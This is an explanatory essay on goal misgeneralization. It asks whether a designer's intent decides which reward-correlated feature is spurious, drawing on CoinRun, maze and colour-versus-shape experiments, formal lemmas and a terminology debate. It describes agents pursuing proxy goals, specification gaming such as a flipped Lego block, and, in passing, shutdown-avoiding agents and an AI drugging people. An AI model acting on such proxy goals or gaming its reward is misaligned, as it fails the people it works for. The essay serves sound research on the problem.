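# Designer intent as the test of whether a reward-correlated feature is spurious

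## Why training levels cannot show which feature the reward is for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by rewarding results. The agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one such as a video game, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, to increase total reward. The agent's only information about the task comes from the situations it meets and the rewards that follow.

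Two programs determine what the agent experiences in training. The level generator produces the training levels, which are many varied versions of the game, and so determines which features occur together in a level. The reward code gives reward when a certain event occurs. It may reward something other than what its author wanted to reward, and a good deal of writing on AI safety concerns that gap. But an agent can also go wrong when the reward code is exactly what its author wanted.

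Several features may accompany reward equally well in training, so the training levels cannot show which one the reward is for. A feature is perfectly correlated with reward if it is present whenever the reward code gives reward in the training levels and absent whenever it does not. When a game has two such features, an agent can follow either one throughout training and do equally well. If the two later appear separately in new levels, the agent has to follow one and drop the other. People watching will usually say that it chose rightly or wrongly. They regard one feature as a task feature, which the agent is supposed to pursue or rely on, and the other as a spurious cue, which predicts reward in training but is not supposed to guide the agent.

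According to the intent criterion, only the designers' intent makes a perfectly correlated feature a spurious cue rather than a task feature. If that is correct, an AI could have faultless training and still lack the one piece of information that separates success from failure. This matters for intent alignment, the property of an AI that tries to do what the people it works for want it to do. The view owes most of its appeal to a fact about training levels that one can establish without mentioning intent.

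### The coin, the cheese and the yellow line

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in the Procgen suite with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the level generator so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with only the screen's pixels as input. Then they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach.

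The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with correct reward competently pursues a goal other than the intended one in new levels. The example depends on the agent's competence, because nobody could have learned anything about the goal of an agent that fell into the first pit.

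The coin influenced the agent somewhat, though less than the end of the level did. An agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen to an agent that could not see the coin. Their agent hit the coin more often than that.

"The end of the level" also covers several features, which a further experiment separated. The training algorithm builds a system with two parts: an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. Within a level, they peaked when the agent stood against the end wall. When the experimenters made that wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the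 wall. One training run with one reward had therefore produced an actor that went right and a critic whose estimates were highest at the wall, and neither of these features is the coin.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents far more likely to go for it in new levels, and more randomization helped further. In those few levels, an agent that runs to the end can miss the coin and get no reward, so reaching the end no longer correlates perfectly with reward. The fix takes only a small change to the level generator, but a designer has to think of the coin and the end of the level as two things, and want the code to reward getting the coin when the two are in different places.

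Weakening the correlation does not always work so quickly. In a second game, the agent was a mouse in a maze, rewarded for reaching cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner, making the region larger from one run to the next. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the top right still works fairly well when the cheese is always near there.

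The first two games set a place against an object, and a third experiment set colour against shape. The agent learned in mazes where the reward lay at a yellow diagonal line in a random position, and then faced mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization provided that the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems, and that condition concerns someone's intent, not the maze. In CoinRun, the old reward code still rewards the agent for reaching the coin after the coin has moved. But a rule that rewards reaching a yellow line does not cover a gem or a red line, so someone would have to extend it.

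Perfect correlation is the clearest case, but the problem also arises when the correlation is imperfect. The same experimenters rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. The training levels did hold some evidence against this habit, since a key on its own never earned a reward, but perfect correlation would have left no such evidence.

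### A grid small enough to check by hand

In a simple example, an agent starts at the bottom centre of a five-by-five grid and moves one square at a time. The level generator changes the floor pattern from level to level but always puts the coin in the top-right corner. A level ends when the agent enters the coin's square or the top-right corner, which are the same square in training. Reward loses a tenth of its value with every move of delay, so shorter routes are worth more.

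A reward function is a rule for assigning reward to what happens. One such function, the coin rule, gives a reward of 10 for entering the square with the coin. Another, the corner rule, gives a reward of 10 for entering the top-right square. In a training level, the coin is in the top-right square, two columns to the right of the start and four rows up. The shortest routes there take six moves, and there are 15 of them (choose which two of the six moves go right). Under either rule, each of these routes earns 10, worth 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9 after the discount for delay. Every other route also earns the same under both rules, because both reward entering the same square.

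Next move the coin to the top-left corner. It is again six moves away, and no shortest route to one top corner passes through the other. The payouts, before any discount, are these:

| Policy | Training level, coin rule | Training level, corner rule | Coin moved, coin rule | Coin moved, corner rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

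Each policy is perfect by one rule and worthless by the other, and the columns for the training level contain no trace of this.

It is tempting to think that a longer training run would help. It would not, and Bayes' rule makes the reason exact. Suppose an observer starts with some odds on the coin rule against the corner rule and then watches a record $D$ of training levels, with every move and every payout in it. The observer's new odds are

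$$\frac{P(\text{coin} \mid D)}{P(\text{corner} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{coin})}{P(D \mid \text{corner})} \times \frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{corner})}.$$

Since the two rules give identical payouts in every training level, the first fraction on the right equals 1 and stays at 1 however long the record gets. The observer finishes with exactly the odds it started with. A million levels from this generator are worth no more on this question than a single one. (Somebody who can read the reward code is better off, since the code will refer either to a coin or to a square. The agent gets only the payouts.)

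### Goal-environment ambiguity

The grid is an instance of a general result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026). The paper models an environment $\mathcal{M}^*$ as a network of random variables linked by cause and effect. The training objective is a utility function $U$, which serves as a reward function. The environment can have many versions $\sigma$, each of which changes the distribution of some of the variables, such as the coin's position. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of versions used in training, and $I$ is the set of all versions. A policy is optimal for $U$ in a given version if no other policy has higher expected utility there.

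Their Definition 7 covers what the grid has in training. The environment with training versions $\mathcal{S}$ is ambiguous between $U$ and another utility function $\tilde{U}$ if

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

In every version used for training, exactly the same policies are best under both functions. The paper calls this goal-environment ambiguity. The grid goes further than this definition requires, because its two rules agree about every policy, not only about which ones are best.

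Ambiguity would be harmless if the two functions agreed everywhere else as well. So Definition 8 covers disagreement. The function $\tilde{U}$ substantially diverges from $U$ if there is some version $\sigma \in I$ in which every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does very badly by $U$:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \ll \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_{\sigma}[U] \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ optimal for } \tilde{U},$$

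where $\pi^*$ is a policy optimal for $U$. The definition does not fix how large the shortfall has to be. In the grid with the coin at the top left, it is 0 against 5.9.

Lemma 1 combines the two definitions. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a training strategy, meaning a choice of objective, data and learning algorithm, and suppose $\mathcal{T}$ may output any agent that is optimal for $U$ throughout $\mathcal{S}$. If the environment with $\mathcal{S}$ is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, then $\mathcal{T}$ may output an agent that goal misgeneralizes, that is, an agent that in versions outside $\mathcal{S}$ pursues $\tilde{U}$ capably and performs very badly on $U$.

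The proof takes four steps:

1. Treat an agent as a map that assigns a policy to each version, and pick one whose policy is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ in every version.
2. Inside $\mathcal{S}$, ambiguity makes each of these policies optimal for $U$ too, so this agent is among those that $\mathcal{T}$ may output.
3. By divergence there is a version where its policy does very badly by $U$.
4. That version must lie outside $\mathcal{S}$, because inside $\mathcal{S}$ the two sets of optimal policies coincide.

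The argument is short because the lemma follows almost directly from the definitions, and the result is weaker than Friedl and colleagues' word "impossibility" might suggest. The lemma is about what may happen, and it gives no probability. It also assumes a training strategy that favors no agent over another that does equally well in training, whereas real learning algorithms do favor some over others. The lemma shows only that if all you know about an agent is that it is optimal throughout training, you cannot conclude that it will pursue $U$ elsewhere.

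The lemma is also symmetric. If we swap the two rules in the grid, so that the corner rule is $U$ and the coin rule is $\tilde{U}$, every step still holds, but now the agent heading for the coin misgeneralizes. The lemma doesn't determine which of the two functions is the objective, so someone has to name it before the word "misgeneralize" applies.

The problem also arises outside games. Friedl and colleagues, who are interested in training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, give the example of an agent that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes in the training set. Then "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" are both optimal throughout training. They lead to different labels on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where one would most want the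 agent's help.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) had described a similar idea some years earlier in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which every action the trained agent takes, in the states it visited during training, is the best one available. In their CoinRun example, the set includes both functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end. They noted that the set is large, because rewards in states the agent never visited don't affect what it received in training, so shuffling those rewards produces another function in the set. To prove a theorem about agents that avoid being shut down, they assumed that training picks a goal from this set uniformly at random. They rightly listed this as a simplifying assumption, since in experiments training picks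 some goals far more often than others.

### What decides which feature the agent learns

When two features fit the training levels equally well, which one the agent learns to pursue depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and learning algorithm to reach some solutions sooner than others that fit the data equally well. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour features that are easier for the network to learn, or that occur more often than the reward itself. This was a reasonable guess, but experiments in a handful of games were only a weak test of it.

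In a much larger experiment, Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, May 2026) trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. When red crosses are the only objects in the maze, redness and cross-shape are both perfectly correlated with the reward. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a new goal object. In many runs, the mazes also held a distractor object that gave no reward. Brown and Young then tested every agent in 276 environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects (four colours times six shapes). They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

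The agents behaved consistently in these unfamiliar mazes. A model that gives each object one score per agent, fitted on three quarters of the object pairs, correctly predicts which object the agent favours in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training had not required this consistency. It makes the agents appear to have a definite goal, and an observer could easily mistake this appearance for evidence that they had worked out what the reward was for.

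The 12 agents with a single stage of training and no distractors tended to prefer shape to colour. Their preference was strongest for crosses and weakest for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. But whether an agent preferred the colour or the shape depended on which shape the colour was paired with. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

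Brown and Young built a model of these preferences that they fitted to all 298 agents, and it puts the point in numbers. Describe each object by a vector $\phi$ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. After training on a goal object $g$, starting from a value of zero and continuing until nothing changes any more, the model assigns another object $\phi'$ the value

$$\frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{\top} \phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi^{(g)} \rVert^{2}},$$

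where $\tau$ is a constant and $SS^{\top}$ is a fitted table of how strongly each feature registers with the network and how far it gets confused with others. The goal object itself gets $1/\tau$. Putting their fitted numbers into the formula, an agent trained on red crosses should give a blue cross about 63% of the value of a red cross, and a red ring about 25%. For an agent trained on red diamonds, a blue diamond comes out at about 42% and a red ring at about 47%, so that colour edges ahead. The fitted table is the same for every agent. It contains no information about what anybody wanted from a particular run, and together with the list of goals and distractors it predicts the preferred object in close to nine out of ten clear-cut cases.

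An agent's earlier training also affects which feature it values. When Brown and Young trained an agent on red diamonds and then on red crosses, it came to value cross-shape far less than an agent trained only on red crosses, and its preference for red grew stronger. The reward in the final stage was the same for both agents. The agent that had trained on diamonds already valued red, which also worked for red crosses, so it had little left to learn from them. Reversing the order of two stages could change the result considerably, but Brown and Young saw strong effects of this kind only when the two goal objects shared a feature. Overall, the order of the stages matters much less than what the agent trained on. Their full model has an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that ignores order fits the data almost as well, at 0.153, while a version that ignores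 every stage but the last does clearly worse, at 0.204.

Agents in these mazes usually favour shape over colour, yet the 2022 agent chose the yellow gem over the red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), which revisits the yellow line experiment, partly explains this. In the original set-up, the software shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made the lines vanish about half the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of that 89% may therefore reflect only that gems were easier to see.

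The experimenters built a cleaner version, with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. The first agent again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most of these agents strongly preferred the gem, though several competent ones had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line and others for the yellow gem.

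The line's colour affects whether agents seem to care about its shape because of how computers store colour. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid, and either works perfectly in training. On a black background, a green line does not appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid finds only the yellow gem and seems to prefer yellow. An agent that relies on the green grid finds both objects, goes to the line, and seems to care about shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation on black backgrounds by checking whether agents that preferred green lines to red ones also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The agents did, with an R² of 0.56, which means that one preference accounts for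 a little over half of the variation in the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a tighter fit.

For many of these agents, the operative feature was something like "bright in the green grid" rather than "yellow" or "line". Few designers would have listed that feature as a candidate. Brown and Young's newer study used a different network and sharper images, and its red and blue each occupy a single grid, so the ambiguity within yellow does not arise. The two studies do not contradict each other, but together they do not establish a general law that agents prefer colour or that they prefer shape. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed. Because a seed can change the result so much, their averages over many agents are more reliable than the result for any single pair, including the red diamond and red cross.

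It is very hard to treat an agent's choice between two features that predict reward equally well as evidence of which one the reward was for, even if the agent is a good learner. Some agents chose the green line and others the yellow gem, though all were trained with the same reward code and level generator. If an agent's choice revealed what the reward was for, then the reward was for lines in some runs and for yellow things in others, depending on the random seed.

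## How the intent criterion sorts features

If the random seed can determine whether an agent prefers lines or yellow things, the trained agent's preference doesn't show what the reward was for. The answer has to come from outside the training run, and under the intent criterion it comes from what the designer meant. One can write the criterion as a procedure whose inputs are a feature, a set of training levels and a designer's intent.

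1. Check that the feature is perfectly correlated with reward in the training levels. If it is not, the levels already hold some evidence about it, and the criterion does not apply.
2. Pick a companion, which is another feature perfectly correlated with reward in the same levels.
3. Imagine a new level in which the two come apart.
4. Ask which of them the designer meant the agent to follow there.

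If the designer meant the agent to follow a feature, it is a task feature. If the designer instead meant the agent to follow its companion, the other feature it correlates with, then the original feature is a spurious cue. If the designer's intent favours neither, the criterion doesn't classify the feature. In CoinRun, the end of the level is a spurious cue because the designers wanted the agent to get its companion, the coin.

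The imagined level has to force a choice. Suppose a coin lay on the agent's route to the corner and the level carried on after the agent took it. An agent heading for the corner would pick up the coin on the way, and nobody could tell which of the two it was following. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give this requirement an exact form. They write $R$ for the true goal, $\tilde{R}$ for a proxy goal that resembles it in training, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under $R$. A level is distinguishing by a margin $C$ if some policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ in that level has

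$$V^R(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - C.$$

If the coin rule is the true goal and the corner rule is the proxy, the five-by-five grid with the coin at the top left is distinguishing for any margin below 5.9, but there is no shortfall when the coin is in its training position.

A verdict also applies to a pair of features rather than to a single feature. The critic's value estimates in CoinRun were highest at the end wall, so one might compare the wall with the end of the level. The procedure gives no verdict on that pair because a designer who wanted coins meant the agent to follow neither, although each is spurious when compared with the coin. To show that a feature is not spurious relative to anything, one would have to compare it with every other possible feature, including ones nobody has thought of, such as brightness in the green channel of an image.

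An intent can also be too coarse to settle whether a feature is spurious. A designer who wanted the agent to reach yellow lines, and never considered colour and shape separately, may have no preference between a yellow gem and a red line. In a caption, Langosco and colleagues include a proviso about this case, "If it is meant to collect lines and not gems". In their main text on the same experiment, they write of "correct goal generalization" without the proviso, which is an easy slip to make with a particular intent in mind.

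### Two designers with the same agent

The main argument for the criterion is a thought experiment about two designers, Ada and Ben, who each run the yellow-line experiment. They use the same level generator, reward code and learning algorithm, and by chance the same random seed, so they end up with identical agents. Ada wants an agent that collects lines, while Ben wants one that collects yellow things. Each designer puts their agent in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, and it goes to the gem. Colour was a spurious cue for Ada, whose agent has failed, but it was the task feature for Ben, whose agent has done its job.

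Ada's and Ben's levels, code and agents are identical, but their cases get different verdicts under the intent criterion. The training setup alone therefore doesn't determine whether a feature is spurious.

The argument is less secure in CoinRun, where the old reward code still applies after the coin has moved. A critic could say that the end of the level is a spurious cue for both designers, and that Ben, who wanted an agent that finishes levels, wrote the wrong reward code. The critic can't make this objection about the maze, because no existing reward code covers the new situation. Ada and Ben would each have to extend the rule about yellow lines, and they would extend it differently.

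Researchers already judge the same behaviour as a success or a failure depending on what they want from the system. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent earned it by flipping the block over. For someone testing a learning algorithm, they write, this is a good sign, because the agent found a new way to reach the objective it was given. For someone who wants the blocks stacked, it is a failure. The example shows that the judgement can depend on the designer's aim in real research, as it does in the story of Ada and Ben, although the reward here was faulty, so this is not a case of two features that correlate perfectly under a correct reward.

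The formal definitions of goal misgeneralization have the same structure. Langosco and colleagues' definition has two parts. One asks whether the agent's behaviour in new levels looks goal-directed. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of that trajectory if it came from something pursuing a reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions, and let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ be its probability if it came from some fixed rule that optimizes nothing. The behaviour is goal-directed if

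$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

on average over the agent's runs. The other part of the definition is that reward in the new levels is low. Ada and Ben would get the same answer on the first part, since it depends only on behaviour. On the second they would disagree, because there is no reward for gems or red lines until one of them decides what it should be. The definition also leaves open how low is low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, so even Ada has a further judgement to make.

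Friedl and colleagues' Definition 7 treats the two goals alike. The word "wrong" first appears in their Definition 9, where a misgeneralizing agent pursues "the wrong goal" in new versions of the environment. That goal is wrong only because someone has named the other one as the training objective $U$.

Whether there is a serious failure can also depend on which goal is the intended one. Suppose Ada and Ben each write a reward rule for the grid. Ada's rule gives 10 for the coin only. Ben's gives 10 for the top-right corner and 9.9 for a coin found anywhere else. In training, the coin is in that corner, so both rules give 10 for entering the same square. Suppose the coin is then placed at the top left. The best policy under Ben's rule is still to go to the corner, which earns nothing under Ada's rule. The best policy under Ada's rule is to go to the coin, which earns about 5.85 after discounting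 under Ben's rule, about 1% less than the maximum of 5.90.

Even a method for preventing goal misgeneralization needs someone to specify the goal first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods based on regret, the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the reward the best policy would get. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and gives it more of them. If a mouse always heads for the corner of a maze, its regret is high when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more mazes of that kind. In one of their games, ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes produced corner-seeking mice until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods prevented this behavior when the figure was 1%.

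Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved a guarantee for an idealized version of the method. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under $R$ on any new mix of the same levels. But regret here is measured under $R$. If the designer had named the corner as the true goal, a mouse that went to the cheese would have had high regret in mazes where the cheese was not in the corner, and the same adversarial training would have removed that behavior. The paper says that the two goals play "asymmetric roles" because of its research aims, and it assumes that a reliable reward for the true goal is available in the levels that distinguish the goals. The guarantee is valuable to a designer who knows what to reward in those levels, but it can't be used to work out what to reward.

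### Does intent alone decide?

The story of Ada and Ben shows that changing the designer's intent can change whether a feature counts as spurious, even when the training setup stays fixed. This does not establish the intent criterion, which holds that intent alone makes a perfectly correlated feature a spurious cue. Similarly, flipping a switch can change whether a lamp is lit, but the lamp also needs power. To support the criterion, one would have to hold the designer's intent fixed, vary everything else, and find that whether the feature counts as spurious never changes.

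A hypothetical robot carries medicine to hospital beds. In every training ward, the patient who needs the medicine has the bed by the window. The designer intends the robot to go to the window bed and says so. In a new ward, the patient is by the door, but the robot takes the medicine to the window bed. According to the intent criterion, the window bed is a task feature and the robot has made no mistake, although the nurses would surely say that it had learned to follow an irrelevant feature.

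A defender of the criterion could reply that the designer also meant patients to get their medicine, and would have chosen the patient over the bed if asked. This is very plausible for any ordinary designer, but it changes the criterion's third input from what the designer said to what the designer would have said. The defender could instead accept the verdict. If the designer really did not care about the patient, the robot did what it was meant to do, and the nurses' complaint is against the designer. This reply is consistent, and it usefully distinguishes an agent that misses its target from a designer who chose a bad one. But someone who thinks the patient's needs help determine what counts as spurious still has no reason to abandon that view.

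The argument from two designers rules out the view that the training setup alone decides whether a feature is spurious. It leaves room for mixed views, on which a feature may be spurious because the designer did not mean it to matter, because it plays no part in causing the result, or because relying on it harms someone. Krakovna and colleagues come close to the stronger claim when they compare the flipped block with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and was pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They place both on a spectrum of unexpected solutions and write that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". That was a fair report of the field in 2020, but it is weaker than the claim that no such way exists.

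### Four versions of intent

The hospital robot gets a different verdict depending on whether one goes by what its designer said or by what its designer would have said. The criterion's third input has at least four versions:

- **Stated intent** is what the designer put into words.
- **If-asked intent** is what the designer would have answered if someone had described the new level before training.
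- **Later-endorsed intent** is what the designer approves of after seeing what the agent does.
- **Reward-code intent** is whatever the reward code pays for, in new levels as well as in training.

In CoinRun, all four versions presumably favour the coin. That agreement may be part of why the example seems so clear, but it also makes CoinRun a poor test of which version people have in mind.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that can be judged by stated intent but not by reward-code intent, because the model picked up the task from its prompt and no reward code ran. The prompt gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer prompted the user for both values before answering. When Gopher was then given "6 + 2", it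 responded "What's 6?" The ten examples fit two rules equally well: ask for whatever is unknown, or ask at least one question before answering. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value of the expression when the values of all the variables were known, which favours the first rule.

In another of their experiments, the reward code is enough to tell that the agent's behavior is a mistake, without asking the designer. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it chops so clumsily that any improvement increases its reward, and chopping sustainably looks the same as chopping as fast as possible. Once the agent is competent, it fells nearly every tree and goes through a long period with almost no reward. The code covers every possible state of the forest, and sustainable chopping earns more reward over a long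 run.

The versions of the criterion classify the Lego block case differently. The reward was based on the height of the block's bottom face, so flipping the block was a success by reward-code intent but a failure by stated intent, and surely also by the answer the designers would have given if asked. Krakovna and colleagues note that the false assumptions behind such cases are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer". In those cases the designer stated no intent on the point, and the reward code contains the oversight.

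Writers on goal misgeneralization often switch between reward-code intent and the other versions without saying so. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the agent trains on the "intended objective". Shah and colleagues say that the scoring function, the rule that measures performance in training, gives the intended goal. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) replaces the training reward in the 2022 definition with "our intended goal". *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, calls the same thing the "true reward", while *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* refers to goals "encoded by the training objective". These papers mostly study cases where the reward is assumed to be correct, so the change of wording does little harm in training. It matters more in new levels, because a reward that was correct in every training level may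 not cover, or may score wrongly, levels that its author never considered.

### The dispute over the word "misgeneralization"

An argument over terminology involves the same uncertainty about the standard. In a 2023 post, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected to people using "misgeneralization" for two different failures. In one, an AI pursues a concept of happiness that matches ours in training but later leads it to lock people in cells and drug them with opiates. In the other, the AI never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of goals that happened to make people happy in training, and the balance among them broke when its circumstances changed. Soares found the word misleading for both, especially the second. He argued that evolution selected primates for leaving descendants, but a primate that invents condoms has not misgeneralized the concept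 of genetic fitness, because it never had that concept.

One commenter replied that this reads too much into the word. "Generalization" can just mean that an agent receives rewards in some situations and then acts in others. On this reading, the "mis" expresses the programmer's judgement of the result and doesn't describe the agent's thinking. This defence fits Ada and Ben well, since the agent's thoughts, if it has any, are the same in both cases.

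Another participant agreed with the analysis but disliked the word, because it suggests that there is "some natural correct generalization" from which the agent has departed. This critic proposed "malgeneralization" instead, for an outcome that is unwelcome without being incorrect, but worried that people would take "mal" to mean malicious. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that in 2018 Paul Christiano had already called failures of this type "malign", in contrast to "benign" failures in which an agent merely stops being competent.

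The first commenter replied by appealing to ordinary usage. When a programmer's software does something other than what she expected, she tells a friend that it did the wrong thing, meaning wrong by the standard of a specification, a plan or an "idea-in-her-head". The critic conceded that this usage was not entirely wrong, and compared it to "misbehave" as opposed to "misfire", but still thought it unhelpful.

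The critic's and defender's points are compatible. The critic is right that the training levels contain no natural correct generalization, as the case of Ada and Ben shows. The defender is right that calling behaviour "wrong" requires only a standard, and that a programmer's plan can be one. But a specification, a plan and an idea in someone's head are different standards. The defender first explained "misgeneralization" as generalizing in a way that makes the programmer unhappy, but during the exchange changed this to behaviour that is wrong with respect to what the programmer intended. This changes the standard substantially. Unhappiness is a reaction to what the agent did, so the first wording comes close to later-endorsed intent, while the second requires an intent that existed before the agent acted.

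One of the people who helped write the 2022 definition judged such cases by the reward. If designers reward an agent for making people happy and it later does so with drugs, it is still doing well on the training objective, so the fault lies in the objective and the case is not goal misgeneralization. This applies reward-code intent strictly. It gives a clear answer only if the drugged prisoners count as happy by the code's measure, and another commenter remarked that much seemed to depend on this.

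The same co-author then conceded that the 2022 definition has flaws, among them that it is "generally sketchy to extend the reward function beyond the training distribution", but knew of no alternative without similarly large flaws. The two candidate features diverge only in new levels. If the reward code may not be a valid guide there, reward-code intent is least reliable for the cases that the criterion has to sort. Another commenter thought the problem was especially acute for current AI systems. A language model is trained to predict the next word of human text, an objective that makes sense only where there is human text to predict. Beyond that, there is no correct answer for the objective to generalize to.

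## Criteria that do without intent

A reward code can serve as a standard even if nobody treats it as a record of what its author wanted. Under the reward-code criterion, the task feature is whatever causes the code to give reward, and a feature that only accompanies reward in training is a spurious cue. One can tell them apart by changing one feature, holding the other fixed, and checking whether the reward moves. In CoinRun, moving the coin moves the reward, while extending the level past the coin does not, so the coin is the task feature.

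The causal criterion is the strongest rival to the intent criterion. It supports the usual verdict on CoinRun with a good reason, and anyone with access to the code can repeat the test. Langosco and colleagues sometimes write as if they held this view. They call the coin the "true source of reward" and suggest that methods for learning from diverse environments might help a model learn "the true cause of the reward it receives".

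### Two programs with the same payouts

In a hypothetical corridor of nine columns, the agent starts in column 5 and the level generator always puts the coin in column 9. Let $a$ be the agent's current column and $c$ the coin's. One possible reward code, the coin program, gives a reward of 10 and ends the level when $a = c$. Another, the column program, does the same when $a = 9$.

Like the coin rule and the corner rule in the five-by-five grid, the two programs give identical rewards in training. If the coin is moved to column 1, the coin program rewards the agent for reaching column 1, while the column program still rewards it for reaching column 9. The coin is therefore the task feature under the coin program and a spurious cue under the column program. Both verdicts are definite, but they rely on a change that the level generator never makes. As long as the coin stays in column 9, pushing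 the agent into that column causes a reward under either program.

Suppose Clara wants an agent that collects coins. She has only seen the coin in column 9, so she writes code that rewards reaching column 9, which is slightly quicker to type than code that checks for the coin. Under the reward-code criterion, an agent that runs to column 9 and leaves the coin behind has generalized correctly, while an agent that goes for the coin has followed a spurious cue, even though Clara would keep the second agent. The criterion correctly describes what her code rewards. But she will call the code a mistake when she sees the result, and she needs some standard other than the code to make that judgment.

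A defender could blame Clara's code rather than the agent, much as one could blame the hospital robot's designer rather than the robot. That defense works for the agent in column 9. It works less well for the agent that goes to the coin, which counts as a failure even though it earned full reward in training and now does what its author hoped. And if Clara had rolled a die to choose between the programs, the verdict would depend on the roll. The roll would determine what causes reward, but it is hard to see why it should also determine what the agent is supposed to do.

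Carelessly written code can still bind people who have agreed to follow it. Suppose Clara publishes the column program as the scoring rule for a contest, and teams spend months training agents for it. If one team's agent runs to column 9, she cannot fairly withhold the prize by saying she meant to reward getting coins. The code is binding because everyone agreed to go by it, whatever she intended when she wrote it. An ordinary training run involves no such agreement. Only the author has accepted the code, and she accepted it as a way of getting coins. The reward-code criterion is therefore fully independent of intent when used to identify what causes reward, but only sometimes independent when used to decide what the agent should do.

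### Causation and "the task"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it does not come from one variable causing the other. It may arise by chance, or because a third variable affects both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both vary with the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. But someone could predict the tides fairly well from how bright the nights are, so a correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still be sensible to use.

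In CoinRun, the level generator plays the same role as the moon, since it puts the coin and the end of the level in the same place. Whether the coin or the end of the level is causal depends on which effect is meant. If the effect is reward, this criterion is the same as the reward-code criterion, but researchers often name a broader effect, "the task".

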